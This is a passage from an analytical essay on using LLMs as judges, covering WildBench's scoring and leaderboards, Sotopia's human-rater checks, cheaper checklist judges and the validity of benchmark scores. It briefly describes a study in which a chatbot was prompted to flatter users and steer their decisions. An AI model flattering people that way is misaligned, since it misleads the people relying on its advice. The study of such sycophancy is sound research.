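LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Lin and colleagues added a length correction to WB-Reward. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. A "much better" verdict stands regardless of length. The researchers tried K values of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, as well as no correction, and recommended 500 characters (roughly 80 English words) because it gave the highest correlation with human votes.

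G20 essay A has 1,250 words (about 7,500 characters), and G20 essay B has 1,130 words (about 6,800 characters). The difference of about 700 characters is above the limit of 500.

| Judge's verdict | Result for essay A with K = 500 |
|---|---|
| A is much better | +1, unchanged |
| A is slightly better | 0 instead of +0.5 |
| B is slightly better | −0.5, unchanged |
| B is much better | −1, unchanged |

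Essay A might be slightly better because it meets the user's minimum of 1,200 words and B doesn't. The rule still turns A's win into a tie, because it depends only on the answers' lengths, not on what the user requested. If a model always wrote 600 characters more than a baseline, all its slight wins would become ties, while its slight losses would still count against it.

The correction applies only to pairwise comparisons, since WB-Score has no second answer to measure against. Users of the leaderboard could choose their own K, for example a smaller one if they wanted concise answers. The paper's leaderboard table and the GPT-4o figures above do not include the correction.

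### The 2024 leaderboard

The paper's leaderboard, from June 2024, ranks 40 models by WB-Reward. Newer models have long since replaced all of them, but their scores are still a useful record of how the benchmark behaves. These are some of the results:

| Model | Against GPT-4-Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B | WB-Reward | WB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 | 35.7 | 65.3 |
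| GPT-4-Turbo | 0 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 34.6 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −4.4 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 27.8 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −46.9 | 0 | 21.4 | −8.5 | 50.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | −56.9 | −23.6 | 0 | −26.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −66.3 | −30.0 | −4.1 | −33.5 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-2B | −87.8 | −73.6 | −60.8 | −74.1 | 6.2 |

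The table supports using more than one baseline, because a baseline separates models best when they are close to it in ability. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are 22 points apart against GPT-4-Turbo but only 13 apart against Llama-2, which both models usually beat. The weaker GPT-3.5 and Gemma-2B are 57 points apart against Llama-2 but only 22 apart against GPT-4-Turbo.

The baseline models also provide a rough check on the judge, because it compared each pair of them twice, once with each model as the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo scored 45.3 against Haiku, so Haiku should have scored −45.3 against GPT-4-Turbo, but it scored −46.9. The other two pairs have similar mismatches of 1.5 and 2.2 points. GPT-4o's lead of 1.1 points over GPT-4-Turbo in WB-Reward is smaller than any of these mismatches, so I would call the two models tied.

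WB-Reward and WB-Score sometimes disagree by much more than that. Gemini 1.5 Pro is fourth by WB-Reward, but seven other models in the paper's table have a higher WB-Score. Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B are also ranked in opposite orders by the two metrics. In Sotopia, GPT-3.5 was clearly ahead of Llama-2-70B. On WildBench, it is ahead by WB-Score but behind by WB-Reward, even though the judge evaluated the same answers for both.

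A specially trained version of Llama-3-8B scores higher than the much larger Llama-3-70B on AlpacaEval, 44.7 to 34.4, but lower on WildBench's WB-Reward, 14 to 21. The smaller model roughly matched the larger one on information-seeking and creative tasks, so Lin and colleagues attributed AlpacaEval's result partly to its choice of tasks and partly to its judging prompt.

The choice of tasks matters because some models' scores vary far more between kinds of task than others' do. On a later version of the leaderboard, from September 2024, Llama-2-70B scored 40.0 on creative tasks, 9.3 on coding and 4.2 on maths and data analysis. GPT-4o scored between 57 and 61 on all five groups of tasks.

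WB-Scores fell between the two versions of the leaderboard. GPT-4o went from 65.3 to 59.3, Llama-3-70B from 60.4 to 47.8 and Llama-2-70B from 39.2 to 20.7. The models had not changed, so the most likely cause is a different judge or prompt, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the drop. The drop fits Zheng and colleagues' warning that absolute scores may shift when the judge changes. WB-Scores from June 2024 should therefore not be compared with those from September.

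### Costs and the combined ranking

The September leaderboard also introduced WB-Elo, a ranking that combines WildBench results with Arena ratings to estimate how well models that are not on Arena would do. Having the judge compare every pair of models directly would be ideal but expensive. WB-Score takes ten minutes and costs $5 per model. Lin and colleagues put the cost of WB-Reward at three to four times as much, or $15 to $20, because the judge compares each answer with three baselines. *WB-Elo Computation*, a technical note on the ranking, gives a higher estimate per pair of models, $15. By that estimate, comparing every pair among 50 models would cost about $18,000, while scoring them individually would cost $250.

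WB-Elo therefore uses the individual scores to simulate the comparisons. For each task, a model wins if its answer scored at least three points more than its opponent's, and a smaller difference is a tie. A G20 essay that scored 8 would beat one that scored 5 but tie with one that scored 6. The results then update the models' ratings, as chess results update players' ratings.

In WB-Elo, a model starts from its Arena rating if it has one and from 1,000 otherwise. WB-Elo therefore mixes the judge's scores with human votes, so its agreement with Arena ratings would be poor evidence that the judge is reliable. WB-Reward uses no human votes. The starting point may also lower some models' rankings. Athene-70B had the highest average score in September 2024, 59.5, but ranked only 13th in length-corrected WB-Elo.

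### How researchers use WildBench now

Lin and colleagues presented WildBench at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Their code repository invites developers to submit models for the leaderboard, but its list of models waiting to be tested includes Gemma 2 and Qwen2-72B, which were already on the September 2024 leaderboard. Nobody seems to have edited the list since then, which is weak evidence that the leaderboard is no longer actively maintained.

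WildBench is one of the standard benchmarks in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source framework for running many tests in a common format. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM (2025) launched HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that compared 22 models on five benchmarks, including WildBench. The team picked one benchmark for each ability and considered whether the best models could still improve on it.

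That leaderboard has also stopped growing. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026, and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. The policy also warns that tests may break when companies withdraw models. WildBench has the same weakness, because its original judge and two of its three baselines are commercial models that their owners can retire.

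Researchers now use WildBench mostly in papers about training methods, running the tasks themselves and often changing the scoring. *SPARD* (2026), which describes a way of choosing training data, reports WB-Reward with GPT-4o as the judge instead of GPT-4-Turbo. Such a change may not affect the ranking much. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked models very similarly when used as judges, so they recommended using just one to save money.

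Changing the opponent has a larger effect on the scores. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares each answer with one from GPT-4, on a scale from −100 to 100. The 2024 leaderboard uses the same scale but more than one opponent, so the scores aren't comparable. GPT-4o's WB-Reward on that leaderboard was 35.7, but it would have been 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo alone.

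*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) keeps the checklist but uses a new prompt that has the judge output only a whole number from −2 to 2. The scale still distinguishes slight wins from large ones, but the judge writes no analysis for a person to check.

Even with the original scoring, WB-Reward probably separates new models less well than it separated those of 2024, because all three baselines are now far behind the best models. If two models write much better answers than all three baselines on nearly every task, both will score close to 100, however different they are. Replacing the baselines would fix this, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

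In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a random sample of 256 WildBench requests, without the benchmark's scores, to build a more detailed map of what users ask for. Their program pairs the most similar requests and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the most specific description that fits both. It then pairs the descriptions in the same way until only one is left. A request for a chessboard written in Python, for example, ends up beside a closely related programming task instead of in a broad category such as coding.

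Balakrishnan and colleagues compared these descriptions with those from EvalTree, an earlier program that sorts requests into named groups. Their method scored 41.7 on how well a description fits the requests it covers, and EvalTree scored 22.6. GPT-5.4 Mini judged the fit, so this measure, like WildBench's scores, relied on an LLM judge. Reports based on the new map were also better at predicting which requests a model would answer badly.

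## The case that a checked judge can stand in for human raters

Supporters of LLM judges argue that someone has to grade open-ended output, and that people do it slowly, expensively and inconsistently. They consider a judge a reasonable substitute, even if it is sometimes wrong, wherever researchers have compared its scores with human scores and found that the two agree closely enough. Sotopia and WildBench both argue along these lines, and each reports such a comparison.

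For Sotopia, Zhou and colleagues paid raters $12.40 an hour, and each episode took 10 to 15 minutes to rate. With two raters per episode, grading one pair of models on all 450 tasks would take 150 to 225 hours and cost roughly $1,900 to $2,800 in wages. A researcher would have to pay that again to test each change to a model's training. Arena collects votes from visitors instead, but Lin and colleagues object that its results don't arrive in real time, its data are not open, and the models don't all answer the same prompts. They add that choosing the better of two answers is subjective and ambiguous even for people.

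### How closely Sotopia's raters agreed

Zhou and colleagues tested that last point on 222 episodes, 180 between two models and 42 with at least one human player. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each candidate rated a sample episode, and the team rejected candidates whose scores correlated poorly with the team's own. Two team members also read the candidates' written reasons. The team accepted 43 of the 235 candidates.

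Two of these raters then scored each episode on all seven dimensions, without knowing which characters models played. The researchers reread the work of the raters who agreed least with others and had an episode rated again if the rater's written reasons did not follow the instructions.

To measure agreement between raters, Sotopia merged its 11-point scales into five bands and got a kappa of 0.503. This version of kappa assumes that two people guessing at random would choose the same band a fifth of the time, so 0.503 means that two raters chose the same band about 60% of the time.

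These raters had also passed a test of whether they interpreted the scheme as the researchers did. Unscreened raters would probably have agreed less.

Agreement was highest on secrets, at 0.95, and lowest on relationships, at 0.16. Agreement on secrets was probably high because most characters leaked nothing, and two raters who both give a 0 agree perfectly. The ranking also depends on the statistic. The paper's pairwise agreement rate, which it does not define, is 85% overall, with relationships near the top (95%) and secrets near the bottom (77%).

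### Agreeing with noisy raters

A judge can agree with a typical rater more often than another rater does, although no judge can agree with everyone when people disagree this much. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, excluding ties. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *RocketEval*, repeated the comparison on the same votes with GPT-4o and included ties. GPT-4o agreed with a person 66.6% of the time, compared with 64.7% for two people.

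This can happen because every rater makes some careless choices, and comparing two raters brings in the carelessness of both. Suppose that one answer in each pair is the one most people would prefer after careful thought, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both pick it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81

The solution is p = 0.89, so a judge that always picked the preferred answer would agree with a rater 89% of the time, well above the 81% for two raters. GPT-4 agreed with raters 85% of the time. On these assumptions, it picked the preferred answer about 94% of the time, more consistently than the average person in the study.

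It is doubtful that GPT-4 and the human raters make errors independently, as this case requires. If both miss the same confident-sounding mistakes, they will agree just as much as if both had caught them.

Noise in the human scores also limits how high a correlation can go. Suppose the scores of two raters correlate at 0.5. Averaging them removes some of the noise, but even a judge that knew the true consensus would correlate with that average at only

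√(2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5)) = 0.82

Zhou and colleagues don't report the correlation between their human raters, so the highest correlation a judge could reach on Sotopia is unknown. Still, a judge's correlation of 0.71 is more impressive if that maximum is 0.82 than if it is 1.

### GPT-4 against Sotopia's raters

GPT-4 scored the same episodes using the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues averaged the human scores for each character and dimension and computed the Pearson correlation between those averages and GPT-4's scores. The first column of figures below is the kappa between human raters, and the other two are the correlations.

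| Dimension | Agreement between raters | GPT-4 and raters, characters played by models | GPT-4 and raters, characters played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
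| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | none given |

GPT-4's scores for goal completion correlated strongly with the human raters' scores whether people or models played the characters, which supports the common practice of reporting the goal score first. For characters played by people, the correlation fell on four of the other dimensions, and the correlation for knowledge was not statistically significant. The figures for human players are rough, though, because only 42 episodes included them. The correlation for secrets is missing, probably because GPT-4 gave every character in the paper's results for human players a 0 on that dimension, and a correlation can't be calculated when one set of scores doesn't vary.

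Noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation for the 0.22 correlation on secrets, because GPT-4 often scored secrets and social rules higher than either human rater did. It was missing or forgiving things that people penalised. On the other five dimensions, its average scores fell within or close to the range of the human ones. That makes the low correlations for knowledge and believability a bit less worrying, because its scores were at least ones a person might have given.

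More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores. When it disagreed, it was more likely to be generous than harsh. The averages show where the generosity went:

| Model | Goal, raters | Goal, GPT-4 | Believability, raters | Believability, GPT-4 | Overall, raters | Overall, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.30 | 7.62 | 7.63 | 9.28 | 2.81 | 3.31 |
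| GPT-3.5 | 5.19 | 6.45 | 6.80 | 9.15 | 2.18 | 2.93 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4.27 | 5.38 | 4.28 | 8.10 | 1.48 | 2.52 |

Compared with the human raters, the judge inflated weaker models' scores more than stronger models', which kept the ranking the same but shrank the gaps. The raters put Llama-2's overall score 1.33 points below GPT-4's, and the judge put it 0.79 below. The difference between the two models in believability was also large in the raters' scores but small in the judge's. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4's averages as judge include conversations with MPT-30b-chat and the raters' averages do not.

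Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could, "with some caution", replace human raters on some dimensions when scoring models, but only on goals when scoring people. They warned that LLM judges can be swayed by the order of the options, get facts wrong and favour native speakers, and that stereotypes in GPT-4 could affect its scores. They suggested using several judges, or larger models trained for judging.

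The check also covers only one judge with one prompt. In a pilot, Llama 2 reached a correlation of just 0.24 on goals. A more detailed prompt left GPT-4's goal correlation at 0.71, but in the paper's table its correlation for social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59. By the logic of this position, anyone who now scores Sotopia with GPT-4o or a DeepSeek model, perhaps using a rewritten prompt, needs to repeat the check instead of relying on the 2023 figures.

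### WildBench against Arena

Lin and colleagues checked WildBench differently. They compared its scores for whole models with Arena ratings for difficult English prompts as of May 20, 2024. Those ratings come from people voting on answers to other prompts, not on the answers that GPT-4-Turbo had judged.

Two rival benchmarks served as a yardstick. Arena-Hard has 500 requests taken from Arena, and AlpacaEval has 805 mostly simpler instructions. AlpacaEval reports a plain win rate and one corrected for answer length. Fourteen models had scores on everything, and Lin and colleagues also looked at the top six separately, because new models will mostly have to compete with the best existing ones. These are the correlations with Arena ratings:

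| Score | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 | Kendall, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, no length correction | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 0.912 |
| WB-Reward, K = 500 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.912 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.846 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.890 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.868 |
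| Average answer length | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 | none given |

WB-Reward is ahead of both rivals in every column. WB-Score, the cheaper metric, beats them all only among the top six models. Across all 14 models, both versions of AlpacaEval have a higher Pearson correlation than WB-Score, and the rankings from Arena-Hard and plain AlpacaEval are closer to Arena's. The last row shows that ranking models by the length of their answers, with no judge, still gives a Pearson correlation of 0.55.

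WB-Reward's 0.98 correlation with Arena scores depends on which six models count as the top. The paper's leaderboard figures reproduce it if the six are GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama-3-8B. Qwen1.5-72B scored 1143 on Arena, one point below Llama-3-8B. If Qwen takes Llama-3-8B's place, WB-Reward's correlation drops to 0.90 and Arena-Hard's to 0.86. WB-Reward still has the higher correlation, but six models are too few to give a precise figure.

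Some of WildBench's design choices barely affect these numbers. The length correction leaves the figure for the top six models unchanged and moves the others by less than 0.005. Using Claude 3 Haiku as the only baseline gives 0.985 for the top six, slightly above the result with three baselines, with a third of the judging. Three baselines may help separate very strong or very weak models, as the leaderboard suggests, but the match with Arena doesn't require them.

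Lin and colleagues also tested the checklists by removing them from the WB-Score prompt. The Pearson correlation for all models was 0.925 with checklists and 0.905 without them. The main table gives 0.940 for what seems to be the same measurement as the 0.925, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That 0.015 difference is almost as large as the 0.020 improvement from the checklists, so the test is weak evidence that they make GPT-4-Turbo a better judge.

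### Cheap judges with a checklist

*RocketEval* makes a better case for checklists, at least for small models. Wei and colleagues first had small models grade WildBench answers in the original format, writing an analysis and then a score. Most did badly, and writing the analysis seemed to be the main obstacle. Qwen2-1.5B's scores led to the same verdict as GPT-4o's on 36.4% of answer pairs when it wrote its own analysis, and on 70.3% when it read GPT-4o's analysis before scoring.

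Their solution splits the work. GPT-4o writes 5 to 10 yes-or-no questions for each request, once. A small model then answers each question separately, so that one answer can't influence the next. The program doesn't record a plain yes or no, because small models often change their minds. Qwen2-1.5B gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions when asked three times. The program instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two words:

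score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model is asked whether the G20 essay mentions young people and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score for that question is 0.75. The essay's grade is the average of its question scores. A second version learns from existing grades which questions matter most.

The table compares judges using the simple average. The rank correlations with Arena cover 12 models on WildBench. The agreement figures are for individual MT-Bench votes, where random guessing would give 33.3%.

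| Judge | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Agreement with single votes | Cost of 1,000 WildBench tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original format | 0.979 | 66.6% | $3,400 |
| Llama-3-8B, separate questions | 0.979 | 63.8% | $71 |
| Gemma-2-2B, separate questions | 0.965 | 57.9% | $28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original format | 0.818 | 37.9% | not given |

Twelve models form 66 pairs. The Kendall figures imply that Gemma-2-2B ordered 12 of these pairs differently from Arena in the original format and 4 with separate questions. GPT-4o ordered 3 differently. The questions also have to fit the request. When every request got the same six general questions, on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, Gemma's rank correlation was 0.867.

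So a judge costing less than a hundredth as much as GPT-4o can produce nearly the same ranking. It is clearly worse at judging a single pair of answers, so it is unsuitable for choosing between two drafts. The method also fails when the judge is too small. Only checking against Arena showed that Llama-3.2-1B, an even smaller model, tended to rank worse models higher, with a rank correlation of −0.357.

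### Models that answer well also judge well

If every replacement judge needs a new check, a way to predict which models judge well would save work. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) tested whether the models that write the best answers are also the best judges. GPT-4o compared the answers of 15 models with those of a GPT-4 baseline, and the paper used its verdicts to rank the models as writers. The 15 models then judged the same pairs of answers, and the paper ranked them as judges by their agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts.

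The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.939 on WildBench requests, 0.971 on Arena-Hard and 0.839 on AlpacaEval. This is consistent with using the strongest available model as judge, as Sotopia and WildBench did.

However, this result excludes the pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order was reversed, which made up 50.7% of the cases on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o could not declare a tie, so many of these pairs were probably close. With them included, the correlations were 0.793 and 0.743. Both rankings also depend on GPT-4o, so a high correlation shows that better writers agree more with GPT-4o, but not necessarily with people.

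Liu and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, using Arena rankings from April 2025 for 23 models. Ranking the models only by how well they judged gave a Spearman correlation with Arena of 0.856 when GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and 0.885 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Ranking them by GPT-4o's grades of their answers gave 0.911. A model's skill at judging therefore predicts what people think of its answers fairly well, though slightly less well than GPT-4o's grades of those answers do.

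They also found that every benchmark of this kind they tested now matched Arena less well than its makers had reported. Length-corrected AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena had fallen to 0.746. They thought this was probably because newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart. WildBench was not among these benchmarks, but its own check is from 2024 and involved much weaker models than today's.

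### Newer checks on social judgments

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more recent check of Sotopia's kind of grading in *Sentipolis*. They simulated a town of 25 characters whose emotions carry over between conversations, and graded the characters with a scheme adapted from Sotopia-Eval. The scheme keeps believability and social rules and adds empathy, emotional appropriateness, emotional continuity and communication. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as judges. Their rankings correlated at 0.895 on average, so the choice of judge made little difference to the order.

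Linguists with graduate-level training scored a sample by the same rules. Fu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Among the linguists, alpha ranged from 0.575 for empathy to 0.871 for emotional continuity. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 added as a rater, the pooled alpha was 0.825.

The 0.825 figure overstates the judge's agreement with people. The group had three people and one model, so half of the pairs compared were two people. Pooling the dimensions also raises the figure, because all the raters can agree that scores tend to be higher on one dimension than on another. On single dimensions, the best agreement between the linguists and the judge was 0.732, for believability, followed by 0.626 for emotional appropriateness. The plain correlations also show weaker agreement with the judge: 0.940 between two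 linguists and 0.805 between a linguist and the judge. Fu and colleagues call LLM judges a "useful but imperfect" proxy, which seems fair.

The linguists' ratings also weaken the argument for using a judge because human raters disagree. Their alpha for believability was 0.806, while Sotopia's crowd workers had a kappa of 0.20. The size of that gap means little because the statistics and conversations differ, but trained people can evidently agree on such things. Where they do, a judge is less able to improve on their consistency. One problem from 2023 remained, as the sample had too few violations of social rules for Fu and colleagues to measure agreement on them.

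*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) shows why a checked judge is practical and gives a good way to check one. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions, many of them after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one prompted to be more flattering. Because there were thousands of conversations to score, the researchers used an LLM to rate how flattering each chatbot was and whether its arguments favoured what the person already wanted to do. Human research assistants also rated conversations as a check.

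The two sets of ratings correlated strongly, both overall and within each task and each version of the chatbot. The correlations within each version matter because a judge could track people's ratings overall just by recognising the more flattering version and giving it higher flattery scores. Within one version, the judge has to pick out the same conversations as flattering that people do. Sotopia's correlation of 0.71 pools characters played by strong and weak models, so some of it may come from GPT-4 recognising which models are generally better. Zhou and colleagues could check this by computing the correlation separately for each model.

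## The case that agreement with people does not show what a score measures

Even if Zhou and colleagues ran that check and found that GPT-4's goal scores tracked the raters' scores within every model, researchers who take their methods from psychology and political science would still ask what both sets of scores measured. If the raters and GPT-4 both give higher scores to fluent writing, their scores will agree whether or not they have much to do with reaching goals. These researchers want a benchmark's makers to first define the ability they mean to measure, and then test whether the score follows that ability and not something else.

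### The step between an idea and a test

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out this view as a framework with four levels. The first is the background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a term such as "social intelligence". The second is an explicit definition. The third is the instrument, which for Sotopia means the tasks, the judge's prompt and the rule for combining the ratings. The fourth is the scores. In an earlier version of the argument, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, complained that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument without an explicit definition. Two people who dispute a score then can't tell whether they disagree about the ability or about the test.

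*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) concerns a study of AI agents working in teams. The study was supposed to count the falsehoods that agents asserted, but its judge flagged any statement that was incompatible with the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake could therefore count as hallucinating, because the mistake appeared in its text. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The error also varied with the condition under test, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. People who answered the same question might well have agreed with the judge, and comparing the judge's labels with theirs would then not have revealed the error.

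Two kinds of evidence can show whether a benchmark measures the intended ability. Convergent evidence is a strong correlation with other measures of the same ability. Discriminant evidence is a weaker correlation with measures of different abilities. A benchmark needs both, because a test of general fluency would correlate with measures of almost every ability.

Even two tests that appear to cover the same subject can disagree. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a tool that searches about 70,000 benchmark items for questions relevant to a described use. Some of the models that did best on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism dropped nearly to the bottom on related questions that required completing a passage. The researchers traced such reversals partly to changes in format or scoring. Sometimes the same term also covered different tasks. For "solving puzzles",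 one benchmark had a question about counting the objects on a desk that weren't gold, while AlpacaEval had a beginner's request for help with a crossword.

### Social intelligence as an average of seven ratings

Sotopia defines what it measures more fully than many benchmarks do, since its seven dimensions specify what the judge should consider, but its overall score averages them into a single number. If one buyer gets the antique chair for $80 by lying about a cheaper one next door, the judge might give 10 for the goal and −4 for social rules. Another buyer who pays more but stays honest might get 6 and 0. If their other five ratings match, both have the same overall score. Someone who thinks social intelligence means getting one's way would rank the first buyer higher, while someone who thinks it includes decency would prefer the second. The scoring scheme doesn't explain why four points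 of goal completion should cancel four points of rule-breaking.

One defence is that the score is a deliberate composite. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Apgar score, a quick assessment of newborn babies that adds up five signs. The total can be useful even if the signs do not correlate with one another. If Sotopia's average is a composite of this kind, low correlations between its dimensions are not a flaw. But the weights then matter a great deal, and someone has to justify them by what the total is for.

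The seven ratings may instead all reflect one underlying ability. They should then rise and fall together, but they would also do so if they all reflected the judge's general impression. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed distinguishing such cases by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods. For Sotopia, the traits could be goal completion and believability, and the methods could be ratings by GPT-4 and ratings by humans.

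The published correlation of 0.71 is between GPT-4's and people's ratings of one trait, goal completion. It should be compared with the correlation between GPT-4's own goal and believability ratings for the same characters. If that correlation were 0.40, GPT-4's goal ratings would clearly contain information that its believability ratings lack. A correlation of 0.80 would mean that GPT-4's goal ratings resembled its believability ratings more than they resembled people's goal ratings. That would suggest a method effect, in which scores depend partly on who does the rating.

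In the 2023 averages, five of GPT-4's seven ratings put the four models in the same order. This suggests that a general impression may have shaped the ratings, but differences in the models' all-round ability would produce the same pattern, so the averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

An LLM judge that agrees with people on one trait may not agree with them on another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares human ratings with those of a group of LLM judges on 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a model was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. The researchers chose samples for their widely spread scores, which tends to raise correlations, so 0.14 is a poor result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the assumptions behind LLM judges, likewise argues that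 researchers have to assess validity separately for each use. GPT-4's good agreement with people on goals therefore supports the goal score, but it does not justify using the label "social intelligence" for an average that also includes believability and secrets.

### Helpfulness as a vote

WildBench takes its human standard from Arena, so it defines a good answer as one that Arena's voters prefer. Arena's voting buttons don't mention helpfulness, although *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on private evaluators, describes the voters as choosing the response they found more helpful. A voter may prefer an answer because it is correct or friendly, or because the other one was tedious to read, and the vote doesn't include the reason.

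Chen and colleagues, in their study of changing standards on Arena, wrote down a simple model of a vote that makes the problem easier to see. Each answer has a perceived quality, q_A or q_B, and the voter has a threshold, r, for what counts as acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality. Perceived quality depends on the answer and the task, but also on how closely the voter reads. If visitors never check the trade figures in an essay on the G20 summit, accuracy has no effect on q unless the errors are obvious. A million more votes would make the estimate of perceived quality very precise, and it would still leave accuracy out.

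### How much six models can show

WildBench's best-known figure is WB-Reward's correlation of 0.984 with Arena ratings among six top models. Six points can fall close to a line partly by luck. Fisher's method gives a rough idea of how much luck could matter, by converting the correlation r into a number z whose sampling error is approximately normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.984 / 0.016) = 2.41

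With n models, the standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which here is 1/√3 = 0.577. The 95% interval is therefore

2.41 ± 1.96 × 0.577 = 1.28 to 3.54

Converting the two ends back into correlations gives 0.86 to 1.00. The same steps give the other rows, with a third decimal place to keep the upper ends below 1:

| Score | Correlation, top six | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.856 to 0.998 |
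| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.638 to 0.995 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.371 to 0.990 |

The method assumes that the models are independent draws from a larger population and that the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution. Neither assumption fits well. Lin and colleagues chose these models because they ranked at the top, and the six that reproduce their figures include two Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models. Related models tend to have similar strengths, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

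The intervals overlap a lot, but that alone doesn't show that the benchmarks are equally good. All three correlations use the same Arena ratings, so a chance error in one model's rating would affect all three. Williams's test accounts for this by including the correlation between the two benchmarks being compared. For WB-Reward and Arena-Hard, that correlation is 0.87 across the same six models, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.18. If both benchmarks correlated equally well with Arena, a gap at least this large would still appear about 18% of the time, so six models are too few to show that WB-Reward is better.

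Using all 14 models narrows WB-Reward's interval to between 0.91 and 0.99. On these models, even AlpacaEval's plain win rate correlated more closely with Arena than WB-Score did. AlpacaEval's questions are mostly easy, yet its scores correlate at 0.95 with votes on Arena's hard prompts. The 14 models range from GPT-4-Turbo to Gemma-2B, and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. A high correlation across such a range shows that a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but not that it measures skill at difficult requests in particular.

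Lin and colleagues chose the length margin by how well it matched human votes, so the corrected figure isn't an independent check. But the uncorrected figure is almost identical.

A more serious worry is that the match may not last. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 newer models on the 750 requests in Arena-Hard's second version. They used each model in turn as the fixed opponent for the others, and also had the judge compare every pair. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, rankings based on one opponent had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with Arena's ranking. This means that, of the 231 pairs of models, about 11 were ordered differently from the judge's full ranking and about 60 differently from Arena's.

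The judge was therefore much more consistent with itself than with people. Its correlation with Arena ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the opponent, and was lowest with the strongest model, o3. Lin and colleagues had reported correlations of 0.89 for the first version of Arena-Hard and 0.91 for WB-Reward. The drop could have several causes, because the newer test used different requests, models and judges, and compared scores with Arena's general leaderboard instead of its ratings for hard prompts. WildBench might do better on the same models, but its 2024 correlation doesn't guarantee that it would.

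### Is Arena a sound standard?

The best-known critique of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, as they acknowledge in the paper. They objected mainly to private testing, which let a company enter several unreleased versions of a model, see how each did and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

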